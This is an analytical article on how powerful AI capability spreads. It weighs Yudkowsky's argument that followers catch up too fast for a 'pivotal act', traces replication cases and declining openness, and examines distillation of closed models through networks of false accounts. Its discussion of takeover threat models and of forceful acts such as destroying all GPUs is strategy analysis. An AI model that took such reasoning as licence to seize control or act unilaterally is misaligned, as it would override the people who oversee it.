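# The spread of powerful AI, and whether it can be delayed long enough for a pivotal act

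## The argument and the terms it uses

Some researchers who study how developers and governments should handle advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a field called AI strategy, believe that others will be able to build a dangerous AI system soon after the first developer does. Other companies and states, and eventually private individuals, would get the necessary knowledge from published research, commercial products and theft, until someone caused a catastrophe. These researchers conclude that the first developer must use its lead to stop everyone else, or governments must agree to stop all developers together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, presented the best-known version of the argument in a conversation in September 2021 and a numbered list in 2022.

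Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches humans across all kinds of mental work, and superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at all of it. Transformative AI is a broader term for any AI able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, including AGI and superintelligence. The first developer to have a given capability is the leader, and those that reach it later are followers. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the leader to other actors, and it is usually called proliferation when the capability is dangerous.

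### What goes into a model, and what copies easily

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is a very large neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, explains that developers train such a network by feeding it an enormous amount of text, images or other data, while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. These strengths, called weights, are the numbers that make up a trained model. Engineers don't write them by hand and poorly understand how they produce the model's behavior. But anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

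*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and computing power) and adds the skilled people who combine them. Computing power, or "compute", comes from thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. For scale, a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

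These ingredients spread in different ways. Data, algorithms and finished weights are information, so copying them costs almost nothing and the owner keeps the original. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to supply them and an inspector can count them. Sastry and colleagues also stress that a small number of firms dominate the key steps in making them. Skilled people fall in between, because a researcher works in one place at a time but takes their knowledge of methods to the next employer.

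A follower can therefore skip much of the leader's work. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. They cannot recall these models, and users can strip out the safeguards more easily and run the models where nobody is monitoring. A closed model is reachable only through its developer, but a thief may still copy the weights, and a rival may train its own model on the closed model's answers, which is called distillation. Algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data, also lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Each year, actors with less money can therefore reach the same level of danger, even if the leader leaks nothing.

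A follower that has the weights is still not the leader's equal, because running a model also takes chips. Sastry and colleagues note that most AI compute goes into running models rather than training them. A group with a stolen model and a few machines could run only a few copies of it. The whole argument depends partly on whether a few copies would be enough to do terrible harm.

### The six premises

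*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021) is an edited transcript of a private chat from early September 2021, in which Yudkowsky took questions from invited participants, nearly all of them anonymous. One asked whether his grim outlook came from technical difficulties or from the difficulty of getting people to coordinate. He replied that it came from technical difficulties, because even a handful of cooperating projects could do nothing to keep somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later".

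Another participant then offered a summary. The nearest competitor is less than two years behind. Alignment, which means making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend, takes longer than that. So at some point a competitor who does not care about safety builds the unaligned system. Yudkowsky's list of 2022 supplied the remaining steps, in its items 4 to 7. Put together, the argument has six premises:

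1. Publication and commerce spread the capability to build dangerous AI.
2. Followers reach the leader's level within months to about two years.
3. Once many actors hold the capability, one of them causes a catastrophe.
4. Only a forceful act that stops the others, or something equivalent to it, prevents this.
5. Making an AI safe enough to carry out that act takes longer than the lead lasts.
6. Delay helps only if it reaches everyone.

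These premises use two measures of time that are easy to confuse. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a given follower reaching it. The window is the time between the leader gaining a dangerous capability and that capability first reaching an actor who would misuse or mishandle it. If the nearest follower is careful, the window is longer than that follower's lag.

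Yudkowsky's scenario in the 2021 conversation shows the difference between the nearest follower's lag and the window. Google's DeepMind gets AGI first, and somebody else gets it within another year. He could imagine the second developer holding back if it were Anthropic. Two years on, the technology starts to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, home hobbyists and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another, and he does not see how the world survives after that. The lag here is one year and the window is about two. If a careless government had stolen the code on the first day, the window would have been close to zero.

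Premise 5 then depends on how two lengths of time compare. Let T be the time it takes to make an AI safe enough for the decisive act, counted from when the leader could first build a dangerous one, and let W be the window. The leader fails if T is greater than W. Better alignment research makes T smaller, while secrecy, security and limits on followers make W larger. Slowing only the leader makes W smaller, because the followers continue at the same pace.

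### What Yudkowsky argues for and what he asserts

Yudkowsky argues for some of the premises, including the spread of capability, and simply states others. He told the 2021 group that researchers earn status and higher salaries by publishing, and that every step from a private result towards a released model uses up some of the time left before AGI. Secrecy inside a company would not last long either, because if 150 employees know an idea, some will chat about it over a beer. In the 2022 list, he adds that the chips are everywhere. This last point is the weakest. Ordinary graphics chips are everywhere, but the large clusters that train frontier models are not, so the premise holds much better for ideas and weights than for hardware.

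He offers no evidence for the length of the lag. The conversation puts it at three months or two years. The 2022 list gives six months in one place, a year in another and three years in a third, and also claims that five more actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the first. Some of these figures describe when the next project catches up, and others describe when many do. Two years is eight times as long as three months, a difference that could easily decide whether a safety effort finishes in time. One can measure the lag for existing models.

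Yudkowsky's case for premise 3, that someone among many holders brings about a catastrophe, rests partly on the number of holders. Even if the first three groups to have AGI refrain from turning it up to a lethal level, he argues, the fourth will not. A participant objected that nobody wants an unaligned AGI, so developers would stop once they understood the danger. Yudkowsky answered that many of them would gladly build one because they think it would be exciting or profitable and do not expect it to destroy the world. That is a reasonable answer, since it requires only carelessness, not malice. But he does not establish that one careless project is enough to cause a catastrophe when other, safer systems are already running. He assumes that a superintelligence could design microscopic machines far more powerful than anything in biology, and refers doubters to Eric Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*.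 Even if Drexler's calculations about what such machines could do are right, they don't show whether a well-equipped defender could stop them.

The argument for premise 4 works by elimination. A developer who builds only a weak and harmless AI leaves everyone else free to build a strong one. An agreement among the big laboratories to hold back would delay this, but as computing gets cheaper, actors with fewer resources become able to build one too. The remaining option is a pivotal act, a deliberate action that removes the danger of someone else building catastrophic AI. People usually imagine it being done with an AI's help. Yudkowsky's stock example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He says he does not advocate this, and uses it to indicate roughly how much power such an act would require.

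Yudkowsky thinks a weak AI could not make a pivotal act possible. He argues that the other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the leader, so if people could work out a way to stop them, they could do it today without an AI. The plan must therefore come from a system that can think of things its makers could not, and he thinks such a system is no longer weak enough to be safe for that reason. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves out cases in which an AI only does faster or more cheaply what people already know how to do. He also considers governments only briefly. When a participant suggested in 2021 that humanity's problem was a failure to coordinate, Yudkowsky mentioned a fictional world that had halted all progress in computing and made powerful computers only at a single hidden base, and added that "Earth was never going to go down that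 route".

He explains at length why alignment is hard but says almost nothing about how long it would take. He argues that developers can train a system only while its mistakes are survivable, and that good behaviour learned at that level of capability will probably break down at a higher one. He also argues that people cannot inspect a protein sequence or the design of a microscopic factory and tell whether it is safe. In the conversation he said that the field was "waiting on a miracle" even if the leader kept its secrets and had two years to work. But he grants in the 2022 list that humanity could solve the problem with a century and unlimited retries. This implies that T is finite, but he never estimates it, although premise 5 depends on its value.

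The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the only guest who gave his name, contested this premise. He proposed that developers deploy only systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour, and that the hardware check the proof before running the software. Yudkowsky replied that one can prove things about the arithmetic inside a neural network without learning anything about what the system is trying to do. Omohundro answered that one could prove limits on behaviour instead, for example that a household robot never leaves the premises. That may work for a household robot, but it is much harder to see what one would prove about a system meant to stop every AI project on Earth.

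Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) gives the fullest argument for premise 6, on delay. If one company closes, its competitors buy the chips it would have bought. If one researcher drops out, somebody else makes the same discovery a few months later. Blocking one coal-fired power plant prevents some warming, but stopping 5 per cent of AI research does not prevent 5 per cent of the deaths, because everyone still dies, slightly later. This is a convincing case against relying on a local ban, but it does not show that partial delay is worthless. If alignment takes three years and the window is two, holding the careless followers back for more than a year decides the outcome, even if some projects continue. How much premise 6 matters therefore depends on the size of the gap in premise 5.

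### From a pivotal act to an international halt

In 2017 MIRI's strategy relied on a "minimal aligned AGI", a system with just enough ability to help "end the acute risk period", a phrase readers discussed under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. MIRI hoped to help whoever built this system, not to build it itself. By the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky had little hope left for that plan but no political plan to replace it. Asked about stirring up public fear of AI research, he questioned the point of a delay of three months or two years "if we all die at the end". He wanted laboratories to let researchers keep discoveries secret, so that a project could at least use an alignment breakthrough if one came.

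AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* made fun of this attitude. In its imaginary dialogue, people spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, give up, and then dismiss the idea of stopping dangerous AI because it would require coordinating many people. The elimination behind premise 4 does have a gap here, because Yudkowsky and his colleagues had ruled out an unprecedented feat of diplomacy while treating an equally unprecedented feat of engineering as worth working on despite the long odds.

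MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, putting policy and public communication ahead of research. Its hopes for a technical solution had fallen further, and after the release of ChatGPT the public and officials took the danger more seriously than it had expected. In March of that year, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a ceiling on computing power that would be lowered as algorithms improved. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

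In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states the thesis, and "it" means a superintelligence built with anything like current methods. The book's website promotes a *March to Stop Superintelligence* in Washington, which calls for an international treaty banning its development. Premise 1 remains part of the argument, as a reason to restrict research as well as chips. *Why a research ban?*, a page of the book's online supplement, explains that new algorithms could one day let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware, which would make enforcement both more oppressive and less effective. The supplement also concedes that monitoring cannot last forever and that humanity will need some other way out. One suggestion is to make people more intelligent so that they can solve alignment.

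The premises have hardly changed. The forceful act in premise 4 used to be something a developer did with an AI, and is now a law that states enforce together. States can do this without aligning a powerful system inside the window, so premise 5 becomes a reason to adopt the plan rather than a fatal problem for it. The plan now depends more on premise 6, because *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that a ban accomplishes nothing unless it works everywhere.

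Most of the disagreement concerns premises 3 and 5. Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI accept all six, with a treaty as the equivalent of the pivotal act. *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* (2026) argues for a stronger version of premise 5, because anyone learning to build a controllable superintelligence will learn along the way to build an uncontrolled one, which is far easier. The essay also calls for a global ban, but condemns pivotal acts as violent conquest. A commenter under the essay, who works at a frontier laboratory, rejects premise 3 and expects the world to survive some unsafe superintelligence as long as safe systems hold the great majority of the computing power. Omohundro rejects premise 5. A Lawfare review of the book regards both premises as unproven, because Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle how hard alignment is or whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat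 humanity.

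## How open publication spreads AI capability

How much a publication helps others build dangerous AI depends on what it discloses. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky ranks disclosures in five stages: a result kept internal, a result announced and demonstrated, a paper describing how to get that result, the code, and the finished model. Each stage saves followers a different kind of work.

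### What each stage saves a follower

An unpublished result saves outsiders no work unless someone who knows about it talks or changes jobs. Senior researchers do change jobs, and they remember which experiments failed even if their employer stops them from taking documents. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer announced a move from Google DeepMind to OpenAI, as Axios reported in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Shazeer co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of the team at the start-up Character.ai.

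When a laboratory announces a new AI capability, its rivals learn that the capability is possible. Until then, their managers must decide whether to commit staff and chips to an idea that may lead nowhere. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough makes the others realise they can do it too and pour effort into rebuilding it. A demonstration usually also reveals which direction to pursue. Suppose a laboratory has ten promising ideas and can test two a year. It could need five years to reach the one that works, but a hint from a rival's demonstration might cut that to six months, even if the rival explains nothing.

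A paper gives a follower the method, but the follower still has to make it work. In *Clopen AI* (2016), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna points out that a neural network can be hard to reproduce from a paper because the reader has to retune its settings, often on different hardware. Krakovna considers code more dangerous to share than papers or data because it removes much of this engineering. A follower who has the code still has to pay for a training run, unless the trained model is also published.

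The most useful stage of publication therefore depends on who is trying to catch up. A large company already has engineers and chips, so an announcement or a paper may be all it needs. A small group with little money can do almost nothing with a paper about a frontier model, but a great deal with the weights. Announcements and papers mostly help the nearest rivals catch up sooner, while released models shorten the window because they reach people who could never have built the system themselves.

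### Three cases of replication

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, shows that a capable team can come close to reproducing a system without knowing its full design. DeepMind demonstrated it at the end of 2020 and described the design only in outline. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months with RoseTTAFold. The team knew the general type of network and its inputs and outputs, but not the exact architecture, the error measures that guided its training or DeepMind's training techniques. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their paper.

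RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a measure of how well a predicted protein shape matches the real one, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90 per cent. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute, which may explain some of the difference. The rest is a rough indication of how much the unpublished details of AlphaFold 2 contributed to its accuracy.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in many steps before it answers. OpenAI sold access to o1 but did not publish how it trained the model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and other laboratories followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic had the technique working about two weeks after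 OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its real lead longer than these intervals.

The language model GPT-3 spread more slowly, although OpenAI disclosed more. OpenAI published a paper in May 2020 but withheld the weights. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier (2022) traced nine similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 and release the result took 23 months, according to Rethink Priorities' summary. This was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022. Meta offered it to researchers on request, along with the code and a logbook of the engineering problems its staff had encountered.

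Access to compute was the main limit on copying published models. Cottier found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities and the release of open-source tools sped up efforts to replicate it, while limited access to compute slowed them down. The companion study, *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (2022), found that replication had become much cheaper in two years because of better chips, published information and software. Even so, only well-funded companies, or collaborations involving companies, universities and governments, had built such models. By contrast, the academics who copied AlphaFold 2 needed 64 graphics chips for four weeks, which a university can afford.

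Withholding a model slows the spread of its capabilities only until another capable developer decides to share an equivalent, as happened in two of these cases. Meta shared an equivalent of GPT-3 after OpenAI kept that model's weights private, and DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights after OpenAI withheld o1's. Other groups, such as the volunteer collective EleutherAI, set out to build open models partly because the leaders had closed theirs.

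Copying has limits. Epoch AI doubts that replicating other laboratories' ideas could make up for having a tenth of their compute. Even a company that understood a rival's method immediately might need three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so borrowed ideas have not removed their need to experiment. The leaders also read their followers' papers, so they can benefit from publication too. Publication therefore helps well-funded rivals stay close behind, but it does little for anyone without a large supply of chips.

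### Why researchers publish

Yudkowsky describes the time left before AGI as a commons, a shared resource that nobody owns. A researcher is rewarded for publishing even though it leaves everyone with less time, and both the reward and the loss grow with each further stage of disclosure. Because Yudkowsky does not expect people to act against their interests for long, he would rather change the rewards, so that a researcher at DeepMind could keep a discovery within a small internal group, perhaps reporting it only to the company's head, and still earn credit towards promotion.

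Employers have their own reasons to allow publication, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Researchers want to show their skill to peers and future employers, and the most capable young ones have the most to gain, so a company that forbids papers will struggle to hire them. Doing original research also keeps a company's staff able to understand and use other people's discoveries. A company loses less than it might seem by giving an idea away, because rivals need time to copy it and the company profits in the meantime.

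Publishing does seem to help researchers get industry jobs. Schneier, in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. Among researchers about five years into their careers, the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with an average number of citations. The two groups differ in both career stage and citations, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect comes from the papers. It does fit Bostrom's account of why young researchers care so much about their papers.

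The commons picture is right about the incentives but leaves unclear how much time publication uses up. A paper shortens the time left before AGI only to the extent that nobody else would soon have found the same thing. Bostrom expects more openness to have at most a modest effect on the overall speed of AI development. Researchers produced about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and most of them surely brought AGI no closer. Most of the lost time comes from a few results like the transformer, and the researchers who published it in 2017 could hardly have known how important it would become.

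### How much the leading companies still publish

Since Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation, the leading companies have become somewhat less open about their research, as he wanted. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers, citing seven current and former scientists at the company. Mora writes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that DeepMind now delays generative AI papers it considers strategic for six months. One of its researchers doubted that the company would release the transformer paper today.

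Broader counts also show that developers are publishing less. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only 4 with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their largest models. In the *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores major AI companies on what they make public, the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, nearly back to the first edition's 37. The index covers much more than technical recipes, though, so a lower score does not necessarily mean a longer lag.

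Company papers have become scarcer too. Industry contributed 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022 and 6 of those of 2024. These figures overstate the decline. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the count of six must leave out some joint work with universities or other partners. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found a milder fall of 14 per cent since 2020 in the share of papers with industry funding, while other researchers cited such papers more.

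*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with a company author at five AI conferences had fallen notably since its peak between 2018 and 2021. The remaining company papers documented their methods better than earlier ones had. One explanation in the study is that these papers are essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. If so, the better documentation does little to help a follower catch up, because companies no longer publish the commercially important work.

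Companies have both safety and profit reasons for this secrecy, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which motive is at work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that within a few years everyone would see that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), other observers noticed that the companies became secretive just as their models became commercially valuable. Either motive keeps the same information from developers trying to catch up, but a company that is secretive for profit may start publishing again if that becomes more profitable.

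The leading companies have mostly moved back from the later stages of disclosure to the second. They explain less, but they still announce and demonstrate what they build. Some researchers expect them to disclose even less. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed the question. Half of them expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. Participants also named obstacles to secrecy, including the pressure to sell, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

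### Whether closing at the end is too late

Yudkowsky thinks a developer who waits until the last months to stop publishing will gain almost nothing, because by the time a system is obviously going to scale to AGI, nearly all the prerequisites are already public. Another group would need only three more months of work to reach AGI, and more groups would follow.

AlphaFold 2 and o1 are fair tests of this claim because rivals already had the earlier ideas and the leader held back only the last ones. Rivals worked out the missing ideas in seven months for AlphaFold 2 and four months for o1. Reasoning models spread especially fast because developers could add the new training to language models they already had. If the last step to AGI is a similar addition to existing models, a rival with plenty of compute could realistically catch up in three months. A rival that had to start a large training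 run from scratch and work out by experiment how to set it up would need longer.

But both leaders had also announced their results, so neither case shows what happens when a company stays completely silent. Gopher is closer to a test of that, because DeepMind had it in December 2020 and described it publicly only a year later, so outsiders couldn't react to it in the meantime. A list of famous replications is also a biased sample, because nobody outside a company knows which of its methods stayed secret.

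So the claim holds for rich rivals who know what the leader has achieved. For them, even early secrecy may now come too late, since the transformer and much else are permanently public. But late secrecy could still delay rivals by several months if the leader also hides the result. That might be enough time for a leader who has almost finished its safety work, but it would help little if three years of work remained.

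Bostrom starts from a similar observation but concludes that early publication does little harm. If advanced AI is still far off, anything a laboratory publishes now would have spread anyway by the final stage, so a project could start open, enjoy the benefits and close at the right time. Yudkowsky thinks closing late is useless because the early results will already have spread. They disagree largely about whether the last ideas are hard to find. If they are, closing late protects something valuable, but how quickly rivals matched o1 suggests that they may not be. Bostrom's plan also requires the developer to recognise the right time to close, and a company under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to decide that it has not come yet.

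### Which kinds of openness are dangerous

Bostrom considers almost any increase in openness desirable in the near term, because it spreads useful technology faster. For the period when someone is close to building superintelligence, his judgment depends on the kind of openness.

He worries most about openness in science and source code because it would make the race tighter. If every developer has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate them, and more of them will be near the front. Suppose that once the AI works, its developers need another six months to build and test ways to control it. A leader who is a year ahead can take those six months. In a close race, a leader who takes them loses the lead to a less careful developer, and a large enough group of competitors will probably include at least one team willing to proceed without safeguards. In terms of premise 5, T is six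 months in this example, and openness has reduced W to less than T.

A tight race also keeps developers from using safety measures that reduce a system's performance. If the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, a developer with no lead cannot use it without falling behind. A developer with a comfortable lead can use the slower version for a while, and might use that time to arrange global coordination to keep anyone from launching the faster, more dangerous one. This part of Bostrom's analysis matters most for a pivotal act because the lead gives the developer both the time to make the system safe and the freedom to use a limited one.

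By contrast, openness about safety techniques seems unambiguously good to him, provided it does not reveal too much else. He also welcomes openness about a project's goals, values and governance, because rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to cut corners, and outsiders can favour projects whose aims they like. He does not assess openness about data separately. Krakovna groups data with papers, and considers both more necessary for research and less dangerous than code.

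He thinks openness about capabilities and forecasts helps society prepare and lets a government see when it needs to step in, but may also intensify the race. He distinguishes this from openness about technical details, though the replication cases make that distinction look weaker than it did in 2017. RoseTTAFold's builders had little more than a demonstration and an outline to work from. When a developer announces a new capability, competitors also learn that it is worth copying, so a government that wants early warning may need to receive it in confidence.

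### The case for open research

Bostrom, who does not advocate publishing everything, gives the best argument for openness, which is that it can improve safety. He argues that a developer gets constant feedback on whether its system is capable but much less on whether it is safe, so it can deceive itself about safety more easily. Outside experts correct this optimism, and he adds that they may also care more about the public good than insiders, whose pay depends on performance. Stanford HAI likewise warns that without training code, outside researchers cannot reproduce results, audit development or check safety claims.

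Most of these benefits do not require full publication. A company can let selected outsiders test a model and read its safety plans without showing rivals how to build it. In 2016 Krakovna suggested publishing the code that specifies an AI's goal while withholding the code that makes it good at achieving that goal. The idea fits current systems poorly because, although developers can publish the training objective, a model's behaviour depends on its weights, which people can't simply read. Outside researchers often need the model itself to find out what it will do, and the model is the most dangerous thing to share.

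Advocates of openness also fear that one company will control the most powerful technology ever built. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said in 2015 that the best defence was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom agrees that openness makes it harder for a single developer to monopolise the benefits, but he doubts that it always favours the many. If computing power is the bottleneck, shared algorithms give more influence to whoever can buy the most chips, mostly existing governments and large firms. If the bottleneck is one last idea, a small group can add that idea to everybody else's published work and win. Musk's defence also depends on the many AIs keeping one another in check, but developers who build on the same public code may reproduce the same flaw in all of them.

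Openness could also make the race less urgent if developers promised to share the results and everyone believed them, because a laboratory that will benefit no matter who wins has less reason to hurry. Bostrom points out that such a promise is credible only if the developer cannot later take it back, which conflicts with the plan to publish now and close later.

In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), an essay about competition between states, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued more generally that secrecy weakens whoever relies on it. A secret project loses the criticism of outside experts, so its managers settle technical disputes by rank and politics. Waste and corruption also grow because nobody can inspect their work. *Security Classification of Information* describes a related problem in government, where officials can too easily claim special knowledge, refuse to share it and expect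 citizens to accept their judgment. The head of an AI company who says that an unreleased model is under control asks for the same kind of trust.

Kantrowitz gives little evidence that the damage from secrecy keeps growing, and some evidence suggests otherwise. The US National Security Agency, secretive from the start, probably knew of an important method of breaking ciphers years before academics published it. Private companies routinely develop successful products in secret. Kantrowitz also defines openness narrowly, as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". Voters and legislators need to know what an AI can do, what its makers plan and how it might fail, but they do not need its source code. His argument therefore supports the kinds of openness that Bostrom mostly favours, but gives little reason to publish other information, such as source code.

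Kantrowitz also accepted that secrecy works well for a short time, because people trained in an open culture bring its habits of criticism with them. This would explain the success of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. A leading project that closed its research for a year or two before a decisive act might therefore avoid most of the decay he feared. But Yudkowsky expects closing that late to fail, and he wants the longer secrecy that Kantrowitz thought would ruin a project from within.

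## How commercial pressure spreads AI capability

Rivals can still learn a great deal from a company that stops publishing its methods, because the company has to let customers use its models to earn money from them, and some of those customers are rivals. Companies that are behind have their own commercial reasons to give their models away, and people who know how to build the models change employers. Investors and buyers speed up this spread by rewarding whoever releases first.

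### Selling access to a model

Customers usually reach a closed model through an API, which lets their software send the model text and get text back. A rival can use the same API for distillation, by sending many questions and tasks and training its own model on the answers. In the strict sense, distillation means training on the probabilities that the stronger model gives to every possible next word. Outsiders normally see only the words the model chose, but people now call training on those words distillation too.

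A model that learns by trial and error may attempt a hard programming task many times before it finds a solution worth learning from. Distillation spares the rival the expense of this search by training its model on the stronger model's solutions. The rival can also have the stronger model write out its reasoning step by step, grade the weaker model's attempts, or invent new practice tasks.

The best-known accusation against Chinese developers is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It alleges that the three bought access through resellers who run networks of false accounts, and that one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the rivals' requests with those of ordinary customers. The three had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through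 about 24,000 accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during this campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic later reported much larger figures. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named Alibaba and five other companies in a joint advisory on distillation (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

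China's commerce ministry rejected the American claims as "groundless and legally unsound". Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state newspaper Global Times that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic distils its own models to make cheaper versions. But Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of use.

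Anthropic has an interest here, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls against China. But it described specific evidence, including shared payment methods and account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The agencies' stronger claim about the core of the strategy is harder to accept. Their list of models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out months after R1, so the list is either partly wrong or refers to later versions. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a think tank report that is otherwise sympathetic to the accusations, concedes that benchmark scores cannot show which gains came from distillation and which from Chinese engineering.

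### How much distillation saves

Epoch AI estimated the effect in April 2026, partly from a case in which the developer openly distilled its own model. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on three tests. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school pupils, MATH is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions on which random guessing would score about 25 per cent. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and R1 uses only some of its parameters at a time.

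| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1 | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1 | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1 | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only about 70 per cent on the other two tests. The smallest model did little better than guessing on the science questions. Epoch AI similarly found that a distilled model needed at least hundreds of times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on MATH, but only several times less on GPQA Diamond.

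Epoch AI cautiously estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed to train a model with broad abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. The tenfold figure matters because Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If distillation made each unit of compute four times as effective, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform like one with two fifths of it.

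Distillation does not require an enormous amount of data. DeepSeek trained the Qwen models on about 4 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each exchange contains roughly 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February come to only 1.5 billion. That is less than half the amount used to train the Qwen models, so these exchanges alone can hardly explain DeepSeek's progress.

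Even with distillation, a developer who wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task still has to run large-scale trial-and-error training, according to Epoch AI. A distilled model may also do well on the tests its makers targeted but worse on other tasks. Distillation mainly helps followers catch up, because they can copy only abilities the leader's model already has.

The average saving across many abilities may understate the saving for dangerous ones. Someone who wants a model to find weaknesses in software does not need it to know history or write well, and narrow skills are the cheapest to copy. Anthropic adds that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. However, a rival cannot copy a model through an API until somebody sells access to it. A leading developer can prevent this kind of copying by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use, but it then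 gives up the revenue from selling access.

### Why followers give their weights away

A follower finds it hard to sell a model that is somewhat worse than the leader's, but it can charge very little or offer the model as a free download. Open weights also suit a company with too few chips to serve many users from its own data centres, because customers who download the model run it on their own hardware. In return for giving the model away, the follower gets a reputation, outside programmers who improve the model, and customers who may later pay for hosting or a better version.

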